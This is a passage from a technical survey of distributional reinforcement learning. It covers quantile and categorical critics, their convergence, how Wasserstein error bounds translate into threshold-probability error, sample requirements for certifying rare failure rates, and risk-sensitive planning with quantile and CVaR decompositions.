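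Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, recommend quantiles for environments with mostly deterministic transitions. For a threshold target, however, rare failures are a reason to prefer a categorical head, which could still represent failures that a quantile head with few atoms drops.

### Finer resolution and its price

The obvious remedy for a quantile head is to add atoms, but this takes more computation and more data. QR-DQN compares every predicted atom with every target atom, so going from 200 atoms to 1,000 raises the number of comparisons per transition from 40,000 to a million. For tabular learning, *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the worst error among the m atoms by roughly √(m/T) after T updates. Under this bound, five times as many atoms need five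 times as many updates for the same accuracy. In experiments in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, critics with equally weighted atoms needed about 10/p atoms to locate an event of probability p, or about 10,000 atoms for a failure rate of 0.1%.

A designer can instead keep 200 atoms and crowd their levels into the lower tail. Each atom then needs a weight equal to the share of outcomes it represents. With equal weights, if half of the atoms described the worst 1% of outcomes, the next bootstrapped target would treat those outcomes as half of all runs. The approximation of the rest of the distribution also becomes coarser. Rowland and colleagues show that their bound on the overall error is smallest for evenly spaced levels. Moving 100 of the 200 levels into the bottom 1% would roughly double that bound.

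IQN has no fixed set of atoms, so it can output the return at a level of 0.1% or 0.01% directly. Its accuracy there is limited by how sharply the network's output can change with the level. The fastest of its 64 cosines, cos(63πτ), moves only from 1 to 0.98 between a level of 0 and a level of 0.1%. If failures make up exactly that part of the curve, the network has to turn this tiny change in its inputs into a jump from the return of a failure to the return of a success. Only one random level in a thousand falls in that region. Drawing more levels from the tail would provide more samples there, but leave less training for the other levels.

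For categorical heads, a well-chosen grid sometimes removes the projection error. With γ = 1 and whole-number rewards, every moved value lands exactly on a grid point if the grid contains all the whole numbers that cover the possible totals. A discounted success reward, whose return is γᵀ, also has a natural grid made of powers of γ, because multiplying by γ turns each power into the next. To find the probability of success within 100 steps, the grid needs 103 values, which are zero and the powers from γ⁰ to γ¹⁰¹. The last power collects successes that come too late. Without it, the projection would move most of their probability up to γ¹⁰⁰, so they would be counted as on time.

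If rewards can take any value, no grid contains every possible return. Adding grid values close to c narrows the interval over which the final projection averages, but this reduces the error from only that step. After a reward of r, the return still needed from the next state is (c − r)/γ, and the critic has to be accurate there too. The grid therefore has to be fine at every value this remaining target can take. A designer must also choose the ends of the grid. C51's range stops at −10, so a return of −50 counts as −10 and the critic cannot distinguish a mild loss from a severe one beyond that point.

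### What the updates converge to

If the policy is fixed, repeated exact distributional updates approach the true return distributions from any starting guess. When the update is applied to two different guesses, both use the same rewards and next states, so adding the reward leaves the gap between them unchanged and discounting multiplies it by γ. Bellemare and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the Wasserstein distance between the guesses, taken at the state-action pair where it is largest, by at most γ. When γ < 1, such an update is called a contraction. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds are enough to reduce the distance to 1% of its starting value. With γ = 1, this argument doesn't guarantee that the distance shrinks, but in a task that always ends within H steps, H exact rounds are enough to reach the true distributions.

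Threshold probabilities can be badly wrong even when the Wasserstein distance is small. The Kolmogorov distance measures the largest error over all thresholds, and Bellemare and colleagues point out that the update is not a contraction in it. If the return is always 1 and the critic predicts that it is always 0.999, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001, but the estimate of P(G ≥ 1) is 0 instead of 1. It is safer to place the threshold in a gap between possible returns, such as 0.5 in a pass/fail task.

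With projection, the quantile update is still a contraction by γ if distance is measured by the largest gap between quantiles instead of the average gap. The projected categorical update is not guaranteed to be a contraction in most versions of the Wasserstein distance. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* shows that it is one in the Cramér distance, which adds up the squared differences between cumulative probabilities, though with a weaker factor of √γ. Each algorithm converges to a fixed point, a set of distributions that the projected update leaves unchanged. These generally differ from the true return distributions, but the average error shrinks as the grid or the set of atoms becomes finer.

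Rowland and colleagues work through a case where the difference is large. An agent moves at random between two states, one with a reward of 2 per step and the other −1, with γ = 0.9. The highest possible return is 20, but it has probability zero because it requires staying in the good state forever. With two atoms, the upper one in the good state is trained toward a target computed from its own value. It therefore satisfies θ = 2 + 0.9θ, so θ = 20, and the critic gives this return a 50% chance. With 100 atoms the overall fit is very good, but one atom is still at 20. If the signs of the rewards were reversed, that atom would be at the worst possible return, and the critic would predict a 1% chance of an outcome with true probability zero.

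Learning from sampled transitions adds noise. For quantile temporal-difference learning with a table, Rowland and colleagues prove convergence with probability 1 to a set of fixed points. The set can contain more than one point when there is a gap between possible returns. For example, if exactly 0.25% of a policy's runs fail just before the end, the lowest of 200 atoms can lie anywhere between the return of a failure and that of a success. Cheng and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that rewards vary smoothly, so their convergence rate does not cover pass/fail rewards. For categorical learning, the 2018 analysis proves convergence for an update that mixes a fraction of the target into the old prediction, but leaves open whether C51's cross-entropy step converges.

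The guarantees weaken further when the agent improves its policy during learning. The means still converge, but the distributions may not. In an example from Bellemare and colleagues, the agent has two actions. One returns 0 and the other returns 1 or −1 with equal probability, so both have a mean of 0. Depending on how the algorithm breaks ties, the critic can alternate forever between the two distributions. The estimate of P(G ≥ 0) then alternates between 100% and 50% while the mean stays at 0.

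Near-ties between actions also cause problems. If the risky action has an average return 0.01 higher and the critic underestimates its returns by 0.02, the algorithm picks the safe action, and the Wasserstein error at the preceding state jumps from 0 to 1. The algorithm still converges if it breaks ties consistently or, for the categorical mixing update, if there is only one optimal policy. These proofs all assume a tabular representation and don't cover neural networks.

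### Critics from 2026

Several newer critics replace the fixed list of numbers with a generative model, a network that produces sample returns. A diffusion model, for example, turns random noise into a sample in many small steps. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that a plain diffusion model makes a poor critic because small errors accumulate with every bootstrapped update and the learned distribution drifts towards a bell curve around the mean. That drift would erase the separate cluster of failures that a threshold probability depends on.

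Their alternative, DBC, starts from a level τ instead of noise and gradually transforms it into the return at that level. Like IQN, it learns the quantile curve, but with a more expressive network. To steady training, DBC adds an anchor loss, which pulls the prediction at level τ towards the matching value in a sorted sample of targets. With 100 targets, the anchor is the smallest target for every level up to 1%. This partly brings back the resolution limit in the tail, although DBC also trains with the ordinary quantile loss.

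*Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* keeps equally weighted atoms and adds a second network that learns the slope of the logarithm of the return's probability density. A sampler can follow this slope to generate any number of returns, so probability estimates are no longer limited to multiples of 1/N. In a test with a catastrophe of probability 0.5%, the method with 128 atoms typically came within a factor of about 1.2 of the true probability. Critics that used only 128 atoms, without the second network, were off by a factor of more than 100.

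The sampler works only where returns are spread smoothly. If returns take a few exact values, as in a pass/fail task, there is no density to learn, and a built-in rule switches back to the atoms. The atoms can still help estimate the probability of rare events if the algorithm randomly rounds it up or down at each update. In a resource-gathering game where the agent died in 0.5% of runs, averaging over many updates with 128 atoms gave an estimate of 0.53%. A single set of 128 atoms could represent only 0% or at least 0.78%.

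## How accurate a learned tail probability can be

A critic can have a small Wasserstein error and still be completely wrong about the probability of reaching a threshold. If the return is always 10 and the critic predicts that it is always 9.99, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, but the critic assigns probability 0 to a return of at least 10, when the true probability is 1. Most accuracy guarantees for distributional critics are stated in Wasserstein distance, so a designer with a threshold target has to convert them into bounds on the tail probability, and the converted bounds are much weaker.

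### From Wasserstein error to threshold error

The Wasserstein distance also equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. A distance of 0.05 therefore limits the average probability error to 0.005 over any range of thresholds 10 units wide. But the error can be concentrated at the one threshold that matters.

How far it can concentrate depends on how densely the true returns are packed near c. Suppose their probability density there is at most M, so that an interval of width w contains a probability of at most Mw. Suppose also that the critic's cumulative probability at c is too high by e. Moving to the right of c, the critic's curve cannot fall, and the true curve climbs at a rate of at most M, so the gap between them takes a distance of at least e/M to close. The area between the curves is then at least that of a triangle with height e and base e/M, which is e²/(2M).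 If the critic's curve is too low at c, the same argument works to the left. A Wasserstein error of ε therefore allows a threshold error of at most

$$e \le \sqrt{2M\varepsilon}$$

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) use this inequality in *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* to bound one kind of error in terms of the other. With M = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the inequality still allows an error of 0.1.

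An error that large is possible. Suppose returns are spread evenly between 5 and 15, so that P(G ≥ 10) = 50%. A critic that places the 10% of outcomes between 10 and 11 just below 10 estimates 40%. Its Wasserstein error is 0.05, because it has moved a tenth of the probability by half a unit on average. A quantile head similarly groups outcomes into lumps, although a well-trained one puts each lump in the middle of its slice of the distribution.

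Because of the square root, guaranteeing a threshold error ten times smaller requires a Wasserstein error a hundred times smaller. At M = 0.1, guaranteeing a threshold error of at most 0.001 requires ε ≤ 0.000005. The bound is tighter for thresholds in a thin tail. If the density stays below 0.001 for 10 units on either side of c, a Wasserstein error of 0.05 guarantees a threshold error of at most 0.01, which is still ten times the failure rate allowed under a 99.9% reliability requirement.

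### What a long task costs, even with a perfect model

Some of the Wasserstein error has nothing to do with data. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, study a fixed policy in a task with H steps, no discounting and known transition probabilities. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, applying the exact distributional update and then projecting the result onto N equally weighted atoms. If the possible returns span a range Δ, each projection adds at most Δ/(2N) to the Wasserstein error. The update itself never enlarges an error that is already there, so the errors at most add up:

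$$\text{Wasserstein error} \le \frac{H\Delta}{2N}$$

Longer tasks usually have wider ranges of returns too. If each reward spans a range Δ_R, then Δ can be as large as HΔ_R, in which case the bound grows with the square of the horizon.

Marthe and colleagues checked the bound on a chain of 70 states where every step pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the true return has a binomial distribution that is easy to compute exactly. Their 1,000 atoms could not represent even the early distributions exactly. After four steps the chance of earning nothing is 1/16, or 6.25%, but 1,000 equally weighted atoms can express only multiples of 0.1%. The measured error matched the sum of the projection errors, and the theoretical bound was only about twice as large. Reducing the bound to 0.05 for this chain would take 49,000 atoms.

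The bound also applies to any criterion that changes gradually as returns change. If the criterion is the average of f(G), and f has a slope of at most L, the criterion's error is at most L times the Wasserstein error. The expected shortfall below c has L = 1. CVaR is also covered. It averages the worst fraction δ of outcomes, which gives each of them 1/δ times its usual weight, so L = 1/δ. On the chain, Marthe and colleagues tried the 10% and 25% levels, where L is 10 and 4, and the error grew with the square of the horizon, as predicted. For the 0.1% CVaR, L = 1,000, so the guarantee is close to useless at ordinary numbers of atoms.

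The threshold probability gets no guarantee at all this way, because its f jumps from 0 to 1 at c and no finite L covers a jump. One repair is to replace the jump with a ramp that rises from 0 at c to 1 at c + h, which has slope 1/h. The ramp never lies above the jump, so

$$P(G\ge c)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\text{ramp}(\hat G)\right]-\frac{\varepsilon}{h}$$

where Ĝ is the return that the critic predicts. This needs no assumption about densities, but the margin h has to be generous. With h = 1 and ε = 0.05, the designer gives up five percentage points. Certifying 99.9% with a one-unit margin takes ε ≤ 0.001, even if every return that the critic predicts is above c + 1.

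### How many samples the theory asks for

The clearest results on how much data is needed are for small problems with a table entry for every state. They assume a simulator that can produce n sampled transitions from any state and action. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting, then computes the return distribution as if those estimates were exact.

Rowland and colleagues found that in this setting, learning a return distribution takes essentially no more data than learning its mean. To reach a Wasserstein error of ε with high probability, their algorithm needs a number of samples per state of the order of

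$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{3}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better even for the mean alone. Halving the error takes four times the data, and going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 takes a thousand times as much. The algorithm relies on the categorical update being linear in the cumulative probabilities, which lets it find the fixed point by solving one system of linear equations instead of iterating.

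Combining this Wasserstein rate with the square-root inequality would give a threshold error that shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so a hundred times the data would cut it by a factor of about three. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the rewards have a bounded density, the error shrinks as n^(−1/2) at all thresholds simultaneously, so a hundred times the data cuts it tenfold. This condition excludes pass/fail rewards, but those are not necessarily harder. In their three-state example, the start state leads with equal probability to a state with a reward or one without. The threshold error there is the error in an estimated proportion, about half a percentage point after 10,000 samples.

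These bounds describe how the error falls much better than they describe its size. For γ = 0.99 and a threshold error of 0.001, the bound of Zhang and colleagues requires roughly 10¹⁴ samples of every state and action. This overstates the number needed, partly because the bound covers every threshold at once, including those near the median, where an estimated proportion is noisiest.

Their extension to uneven data matters more for reliability, because failures often involve states that the dataset rarely visits. When a dataset favors some states, the guarantee depends on the total number of samples multiplied by the frequency of the least-visited state-action pair. If that pair makes up one in 10,000 samples, a dataset of a million transitions has the same guarantee as about 100 samples of each pair.

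### Quantiles where returns are sparse

Three papers from 2026 give a similar theory for critics that store m quantiles. Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, bound the largest error among the m atoms by roughly √(m/n). If no quantile is off by more than e, a designer can conclude that P(G ≥ c) is at least the probability that the critic assigns to returns of c + e or more. But the constant in front of √(m/n) grows where the density of returns is low, since a quantile's error is roughly the error in cumulative probability divided by the density. If the density near the 0.1% quantile is 0.0001 per unit of return, a probability error of 0.0001 moves that quantile by about one unit.

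In *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) show that adding atoms can make this worse, depending on the rewards. If the reward densities stay above some positive constant, the largest error shrinks as 1/√n however many atoms the critic has. If the densities fall to zero at the ends of the reward range, the average error is still well controlled, but the errors in the extreme atoms may not be. They construct a two-state problem in which the variance of the lowest atom, the one a quantile floor depends on, grows almost in proportion to the number of atoms m. They also prove that no other estimator can reduce this growth by more than logarithmic factors.

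Low density affects a threshold probability at a fixed c less than it affects a quantile, because the error in the probability is roughly the error in a quantile's position multiplied by the density near c. Where few returns lie near c, even a large position error changes the estimated probability only slightly. In a sparse tail it is therefore safer to fix the return threshold and estimate the probability than to fix the probability and estimate the return, provided that the critic has enough atoms to represent the failures.

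Storing only m atoms also causes an error that more data cannot remove. Cheng and colleagues bound this error by 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the true quantile curve over a step of 1/(2m) in quantile level. If the curve is smooth, the bound goes to zero as m grows. If the curve jumps from the return of a failure to the return of a success, the largest change is the size of the jump for every m, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

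### Confidence intervals

The same papers also give confidence intervals for individual estimates. Cheng and colleagues provide them for the average of any smooth function of the return. In a two-state test with 1,000 repetitions, their nominal 95% intervals contained the right value 83–86% of the time with 10 samples per state, and 93–95% of the time with 100. The theory doesn't cover threshold probabilities because the step function that defines them isn't smooth, but it would cover a ramp with rounded corners. The intervals are also centred on the m-atom approximation, so they leave out the storage error.

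These intervals assume that the designer fixed the sample size beforehand, so stopping when an estimate looks good invalidates them. In *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) build intervals that stay valid under such monitoring. Any candidate set of quantiles implies how often the next bootstrapped target should fall below each of them. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against those frequencies on every new transition. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The method discards a candidate once the money reaches 20 units, and the interval consists of the remaining candidates. Its width shrinks as √(log log T / T) after T observations, slightly slower than the usual 1/√T, and Cheng and Zhang prove that no method that stays valid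 under monitoring can achieve a faster rate.

One of their tests is close to a reliability problem. They built a 15-state model from a simulator of blood sugar under insulin treatment. They then estimated the 5% quantile of the return, on a scale from 0 to 10, from the state of dangerously low blood sugar. Under the policy, the patient is in that state only 0.55% of the time. Each run had 500,000 sampling rounds.

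| How the data arrive | Samples from the dangerous state | Width, fixed sample size | Width, valid at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state, every round | 500,000 | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| One random state per round | about 33,000 | 0.062 | 0.049 |
| One continuous trajectory | about 2,800 | 1.134 | 0.276 |

On a continuous trajectory, which is how a deployed system gathers data, the anytime interval is about 15 times as wide as in the first row. Rare visits alone would explain a factor of about 13. The fixed-size interval is more than 160 times as wide, which Cheng and Zhang suspect is due to the learner's slow recovery from its starting values. That interval also contained the true value only 84% of the time at the first checkpoint, after 50,000 rounds.

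The method also works on real data. With 175,391 transitions from Belgian electricity settlement records, the anytime interval for one state's 10% quantile was 5.70 to 5.81, again on a scale from 0 to 10. But the most extreme level in these tests is 5%, and a 99.9% requirement concerns the 0.1% level, which is fifty times smaller.

Deep critics break most of the assumptions behind these results, so the size of their error has to be measured. The theory assumes a finite list of states, each with its own parameters and visited often enough. It also assumes a policy that stays fixed while the data are collected, and rewards with a continuous density that is positive throughout their range, which rules out a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The proofs also rely on the projected update being a contraction, and fitting a neural network to the targets may not preserve that. Cheng and Zhang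 list function approximation and continuous states as future work.

### One failure in a thousand

The designer can estimate the failure rate without a critic by running the policy and counting failures. If the policy fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, this falls to 5% at n = 2,995, so about 3,000 runs without a failure support a claim of 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence. In general, n runs without a failure support a failure rate below 3/n at that confidence, which is known as the rule of three. If one run fails, the same claim of 99.9% reliability requires about 4,740 runs in total.

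The test often rejects good policies. One that fails in 0.05% of runs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 rollouts without a failure. The test is also easy to misuse by trying many policies. If a team tests 20 policies that each fail in exactly 0.1% of runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one has no failures in its 3,000 rollouts.

Estimating a failure rate takes more data than ruling out a high one. If the true rate is 0.1%, the number of failures in 1,000 rollouts has a mean of one and a standard deviation of about one, so the estimated rate has a relative error of about 100%. No failures occur in 37% of such experiments. Cutting the relative error to 10% takes about 100 failures, and so about 100,000 rollouts.

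### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting failures discards much of the information in the runs, because a run that barely succeeded counts the same as one that succeeded easily. If the returns follow a normal distribution, near misses also help estimate how likely failure is, and a designer can estimate the mean and standard deviation from all 1,000 runs and use them to calculate the tail probability.

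In a normal distribution, a failure rate of 0.1% puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations below the mean. Estimating that distance from the mean and standard deviation of 1,000 runs gives a standard error of √((1 + 3.09²/2)/1,000) ≈ 0.076 standard deviations. At that distance, an error of 0.01 standard deviations changes the tail probability by about 3.4%, so the relative error is about 26%. Counting failures would take about 15,000 runs to be as accurate.

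This gain comes entirely from the assumed shape. Suppose the returns instead follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve but has heavier tails. The probability of a return at least 3.09 standard deviations below the mean is then about 0.5%, but the Gaussian formula gives 0.1%.

The fit is worse when failures form a separate cluster. Suppose 99.9% of runs return about 100 with a standard deviation of 5, the rest crash and return 0, and the threshold is 60. If none of the 1,000 runs crashes, the fitted curve puts the threshold 8 standard deviations below the mean. If one does, the fitted mean drops only to 99.9 and the standard deviation rises to about 5.9. The fit then gives a failure rate below one in a billion, even though one of the 1,000 runs failed.

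Extreme-value methods assume less. Instead of a shape for the whole distribution, they use a classical theorem about its far end: for most ordinary continuous distributions, the amounts by which outcomes fall below a sufficiently low level u follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has only two parameters. This gives

$$P(G<c)\approx P(G<u)\left(1+\frac{\xi\,(u-c)}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

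where σ sets the scale and ξ how quickly the tail thins out. At ξ = 0 the bracketed term becomes an exponential decay. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative one gives a tail that stops at a definite worst value.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fall below u = 20, the failure threshold is c = 10, and the fit gives σ = 2.5 and ξ = 0. The estimated failure rate is then 5% × e⁻⁴, or about 0.09%, even though the data may include no failures. But with only 50 shortfalls, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14. If σ stays the same, the estimate is 0.21% at ξ = 0.14 and 0.014% at ξ = −0.14. Errors in σ and ξ partly offset each other when the two are fitted together, and the overall relative error is roughly 80%, not much better than from counting failures. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, where 1,000 runs would usually contain no failures, one standard error changes the estimate by a factor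 of about eight in either direction.

Fitting a tail makes sense where failures are the far end of something gradual, such as lateness or overspending. It cannot reveal a separate cluster of failures that the data don't contain. Sometimes it helps to measure something other than the return. For example, a robot that clears an obstacle by a centimetre may earn the same return as one that clears it by a metre, but the designer can fit the tail of the clearances, which show the near misses.

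### Sharing data between states

Bootstrapping is another way to get more out of rare events, because it lets the estimate for one state use data from runs that started in other states. Suppose 1% of runs from a given start enter a risky state, and 10% of visits to that state end in failure, for a failure rate of 0.1%. In 1,000 rollouts from this start, the agent enters the risky state about ten times and fails about once. A bootstrapped critic trained only on these rollouts multiplies an estimated 1% by a very noisy estimate of the 10%, so its relative error is about 100%, the same as from counting failures.

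If runs from other starting points also pass through the risky state, bringing the total to 1,000 visits, the estimated failure rate there has a relative error of about 10%. The estimated chance of entering the state from the original start still has a relative error of about 31%, so the combined error is about 33%. Counting failures in rollouts from the original start would take over 9,000 rollouts to reach the same error.

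The gain depends on the state including everything that affects what happens next. For example, a delivery robot might reach a steep ramp with a low battery on one route and a full battery on another. If the state omits the battery level, the pooled failure rate is too low for the first route and too high for the second.

A neural network also pools data between states that only look similar. Suppose it does not distinguish the risky state from a safe one that appears nine times as often in the training data, mostly in runs that began elsewhere. It will learn a failure rate of about 1% for both. If only the risky state is reachable from the original start, the critic's estimate for that start drops from 0.1% to 0.01%. A designer who tolerates a 0.05% failure rate would then accept a policy that fails twice as often as allowed.

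## Choosing actions from a return distribution

Even with a perfect critic, an agent needs a rule for choosing actions from the predicted returns. For a reliability target, it can pick the action most likely to reach the threshold, but if it ignores the reward it has already earned, it can do worse than an agent that maximises the mean.

In one example task with two steps, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 3 and a gamble that gives 6 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The agent succeeds if its total reward is at least 6. The state at the second step does not include the first reward, and the critic's return distributions for both options are exact.

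| Rule at the second step | After a 0 | After a 4 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | sure 3, fails | sure 3, succeeds | 50% |
| Highest chance of earning 6 from here | gamble, 40% | gamble, 40% | 40% |
| Highest chance of earning what is still missing | gamble, 40% | sure 3, succeeds | 70% |

The gamble's mean is only 2.4, so an agent that maximises the mean always takes the sure 3. An agent that maximises its chance of earning at least 6 from the second step onwards always gambles, because the gamble gives it a 40% chance and the sure 3 gives it none. After a first reward of 4, gambling is a mistake, because the agent needs only 2 more and the sure 3 is enough. Subtracting past rewards from the threshold fixes this and raises the success rate to 70%.

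A better critic cannot close this gap because the state lacks the necessary information. An agent that ignores the first payoff and gambles with probability p succeeds with probability 0.5 − 0.1p, which is at most 50%.

### What planning without memory can optimise

Marthe and colleagues worked out which objectives a planner can optimise exactly without such memory, in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Their planner is given a model of the task and uses exact return distributions, with no projection. It works backwards from the last step. At each state it computes the return distribution of every action, given the choices it has already made for later states, and keeps the action that scores highest on the objective. An objective can be optimised exactly if this procedure finds the best policy in every possible task.

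They prove that such an objective must have two properties. Independence means that if distribution A scores higher than B, mixing each with the same third distribution in the same proportions cannot reverse the order. The planner needs this because the return distribution at one state is a mixture of those at the next states. The translation property means that adding the same constant to every return in A and B cannot reverse their order. The planner needs this because it chooses later actions without using the rewards that came before.

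The threshold probability satisfies independence, because the success rate of a mixture is the weighted average of the separate success rates. It lacks the translation property, as the two-step task shows. With a threshold of 6, the gamble succeeds 40% of the time and the sure 3 never does. Adding 4 to every return raises the sure option to 7, so it always succeeds, while the gamble still succeeds 40% of the time.

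Choosing the action with the highest quantile at each state may not maximize that quantile for the whole task. For example, an agent may have to choose between a sure return of 5 and a risky option that returns 0 in 18% of runs and 10 otherwise. Their 10% quantiles are 5 and 0, so the sure 5 looks better. But suppose the agent faces this choice with probability 1/2 and otherwise receives 10. If it plans to take the sure 5, the 10% quantile of the whole task is 5. If it plans to take the risky option, the 10% quantile is 10, because only 9% of runs return 0.

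For objectives that change continuously with the Wasserstein distance, Marthe and colleagues show that only one family survives both tests, up to rescalings that leave the ranking of policies unchanged:

$$U_\lambda(G)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda G}\right]$$

This is the exponential utility, which approaches the mean as λ goes to zero. A positive λ favours policies with a chance of very high returns, and a negative λ penalises low ones. It has the translation property because adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the utility. Tuning λ does not help in the two-step task. The agent always gambles if λ is above about 0.135 and always takes the 3 if it is below, so it succeeds in 40% or 50% of runs.

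This theorem does not cover the threshold probability, which jumps instead of changing continuously, but the failure of the translation property is enough to rule it out. The theorem also limits what the distribution can contribute to planning, because ordinary recursions that store one number per state and action already optimise the mean and the exponential utility. Marthe and colleagues conclude that the benefits of distributional methods lie elsewhere, such as in more stable learning. With discounting, the ordinary recursion no longer optimises even the exponential utility, because λ has to change from step to step.

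### Risk over a whole run and risk at each step

A risk criterion is static if it applies to the whole run, as a reliability requirement does, and dynamic if it applies again at every step, to the reward plus the risk-adjusted value of the next state. A planner can solve a dynamic criterion backwards without remembering earlier steps, but the resulting policy may differ from the best one under the static criterion.

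For example, suppose the first step gives a reward of 0 or 100 with equal chance, and the agent then chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 0 or 10 with equal chance. The objective is the 50% CVaR, the average over the worst half of outcomes. In the static version, the worst half of all runs are those that began with a 0. In those runs, gambling gives an average of 5 and the sure option gives 1, so the best policy gambles after a 0. In the dynamic version, the agent compares the two options using only the second-step rewards. The worst half of the gamble's outcomes give 0, so the agent takes the sure 1.

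The gap widens with the length of the task. If each of ten fair coin flips gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the average total in the worst half of runs is about 3.8. The dynamic 50% CVaR is 0, because it counts only the worst half of outcomes at each flip, which is tails. Ten tails in a row has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

Many risk-sensitive agents optimise neither version. The standard way to make IQN risk-averse is to feed it only low quantile levels, say from 0 to 50%, average the outputs for each action, and pick the action with the highest average. At each state, the agent then maximises the CVaR of the return from that state onward, assuming that it keeps to its current policy. In the example above it takes the sure 1, and its policy has a static CVaR of 1 although 5 was available. This would happen even if the tail outputs were perfectly accurate.

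Marthe and colleagues point out that such updates cannot guarantee an optimal policy for the criterion they use. They also note that in some tasks such agents have earned higher average returns or learned faster than ordinary agents, perhaps because the different criterion makes them explore differently. These gains can be a good reason to use such an agent, but they don't show that it has maximised its CVaR.

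### Sharing out a tolerated failure rate

An agent can also repair a static criterion by remembering its risk level instead of its past rewards. A designer who tolerates a 30% failure rate can allow different rates in the states that may come next, as long as they average 30%. In the two-step task, the agent allows no failures after a 4, where the sure 3 brings the total to 7. After a 0, it allows a 60% failure rate and takes the gamble, which reaches 6 in 40% of those runs. Failures average 30%, so the policy reaches a total of at least 6 in 70% of all runs.

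Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this method is exact for quantiles. In the notation used so far, the best achievable quantile satisfies

$$q_\delta=\sup_{\delta_s}\ \min_s\ q_{\delta_s}(s)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_s p_s\,\delta_s\le\delta$$

Here p_s is the probability of reaching state s, δ_s is the failure rate allowed there, and q_{δ_s}(s) is the best total the agent can guarantee through s at that failure rate. The agent's state must include its current allowed failure rate.

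The formula uses the upper of the two quantile definitions. Under the lower one, the 30% quantile of the 70% policy is 0 instead of 6. The best policy by that measure takes the sure 3 after a 0, so it succeeds in at most 50% of runs. Hau and colleagues show that the lower quantile has its own decomposition, in which the allowances must sum to strictly less than δ. They also show that an earlier method for the lower quantile used the wrong inequality.

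For CVaR the analogous method evaluates a fixed policy correctly but can fail when the planner also chooses the policy. Let ζ_s be the share of the worst runs that pass through state s. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta=\min_{\zeta}\ \sum_s\zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\delta\zeta_s/p_s}(s)$$

where the shares add up to 1 and no risk level exceeds 1. A popular family of algorithms inserts a maximum over actions inside the sum, so that each state has a best action for each risk level.

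Hau and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally likely starting states and a 50% CVaR. In one state the agent receives 10. In the other it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise.

- If the agent takes the sure 0, the worst half of runs all return 0, so the CVaR is 0.
- If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that lose 50 and another 30% that return 10, so the CVaR is −14.

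The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the algorithm reports 4. For every possible share ζ of bad runs that pass through the choice, it picks the better action, and then it takes the lowest result across all shares. This occurs at ζ = 0.6, where both actions have a CVaR of 0 and the other state contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4. But the agent's action determines the share, which is 100% for the sure 0 and 40% for the gamble, so neither action achieves the reported 4. Worse, the algorithm may return the gamble, because the two actions tie at a share of 60%.

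A finer grid of risk levels does not remove the error, which comes from exchanging the order of the maximum and the minimum. The quantile formula avoids this error because it maximises over both the allowances and the actions, and the order of two maxima does not matter. The counterexample contradicts published optimality claims for an influential 2015 algorithm by Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone and for several later algorithms. A similar method for another criterion, the entropic value at risk, can be wrong even for a fixed policy. Methods that track past rewards instead of risk levels are unaffected.

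### Adding the remaining target to the state

Ávila Pires and colleagues build a general theory on tracking past rewards, an idea that Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011 for CVaR. The augmented state consists of the ordinary state and the remaining target b, which starts at the threshold c. After a reward r it becomes

$$b'=\frac{b-r}{\gamma}$$

With a threshold of 6, a reward of 4 and no discounting, the remaining target is 2. With γ = 0.9 it is 2.22, because the next reward will count for only 90% as much. (The paper tracks the stock, which is −b.) If G_t is the return from step t onwards and b_t the remaining target at that step, then

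$$G_0-c=\gamma^t\,(G_t-b_t)$$

The final margin over the threshold is therefore a positive multiple of the margin at any later step. The run reaches the threshold exactly when the return from step t reaches b_t, so b_t is all the agent needs to remember about its past rewards.

The critic must also take b as an input, because the agent's later choices, and hence its returns, depend on it. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe a 2022 agent by Lim and Malik that aims to minimise the expected shortfall. It tracks past rewards during a run and uses them to pick actions, but it learns only one return distribution per state and action for all remaining targets.

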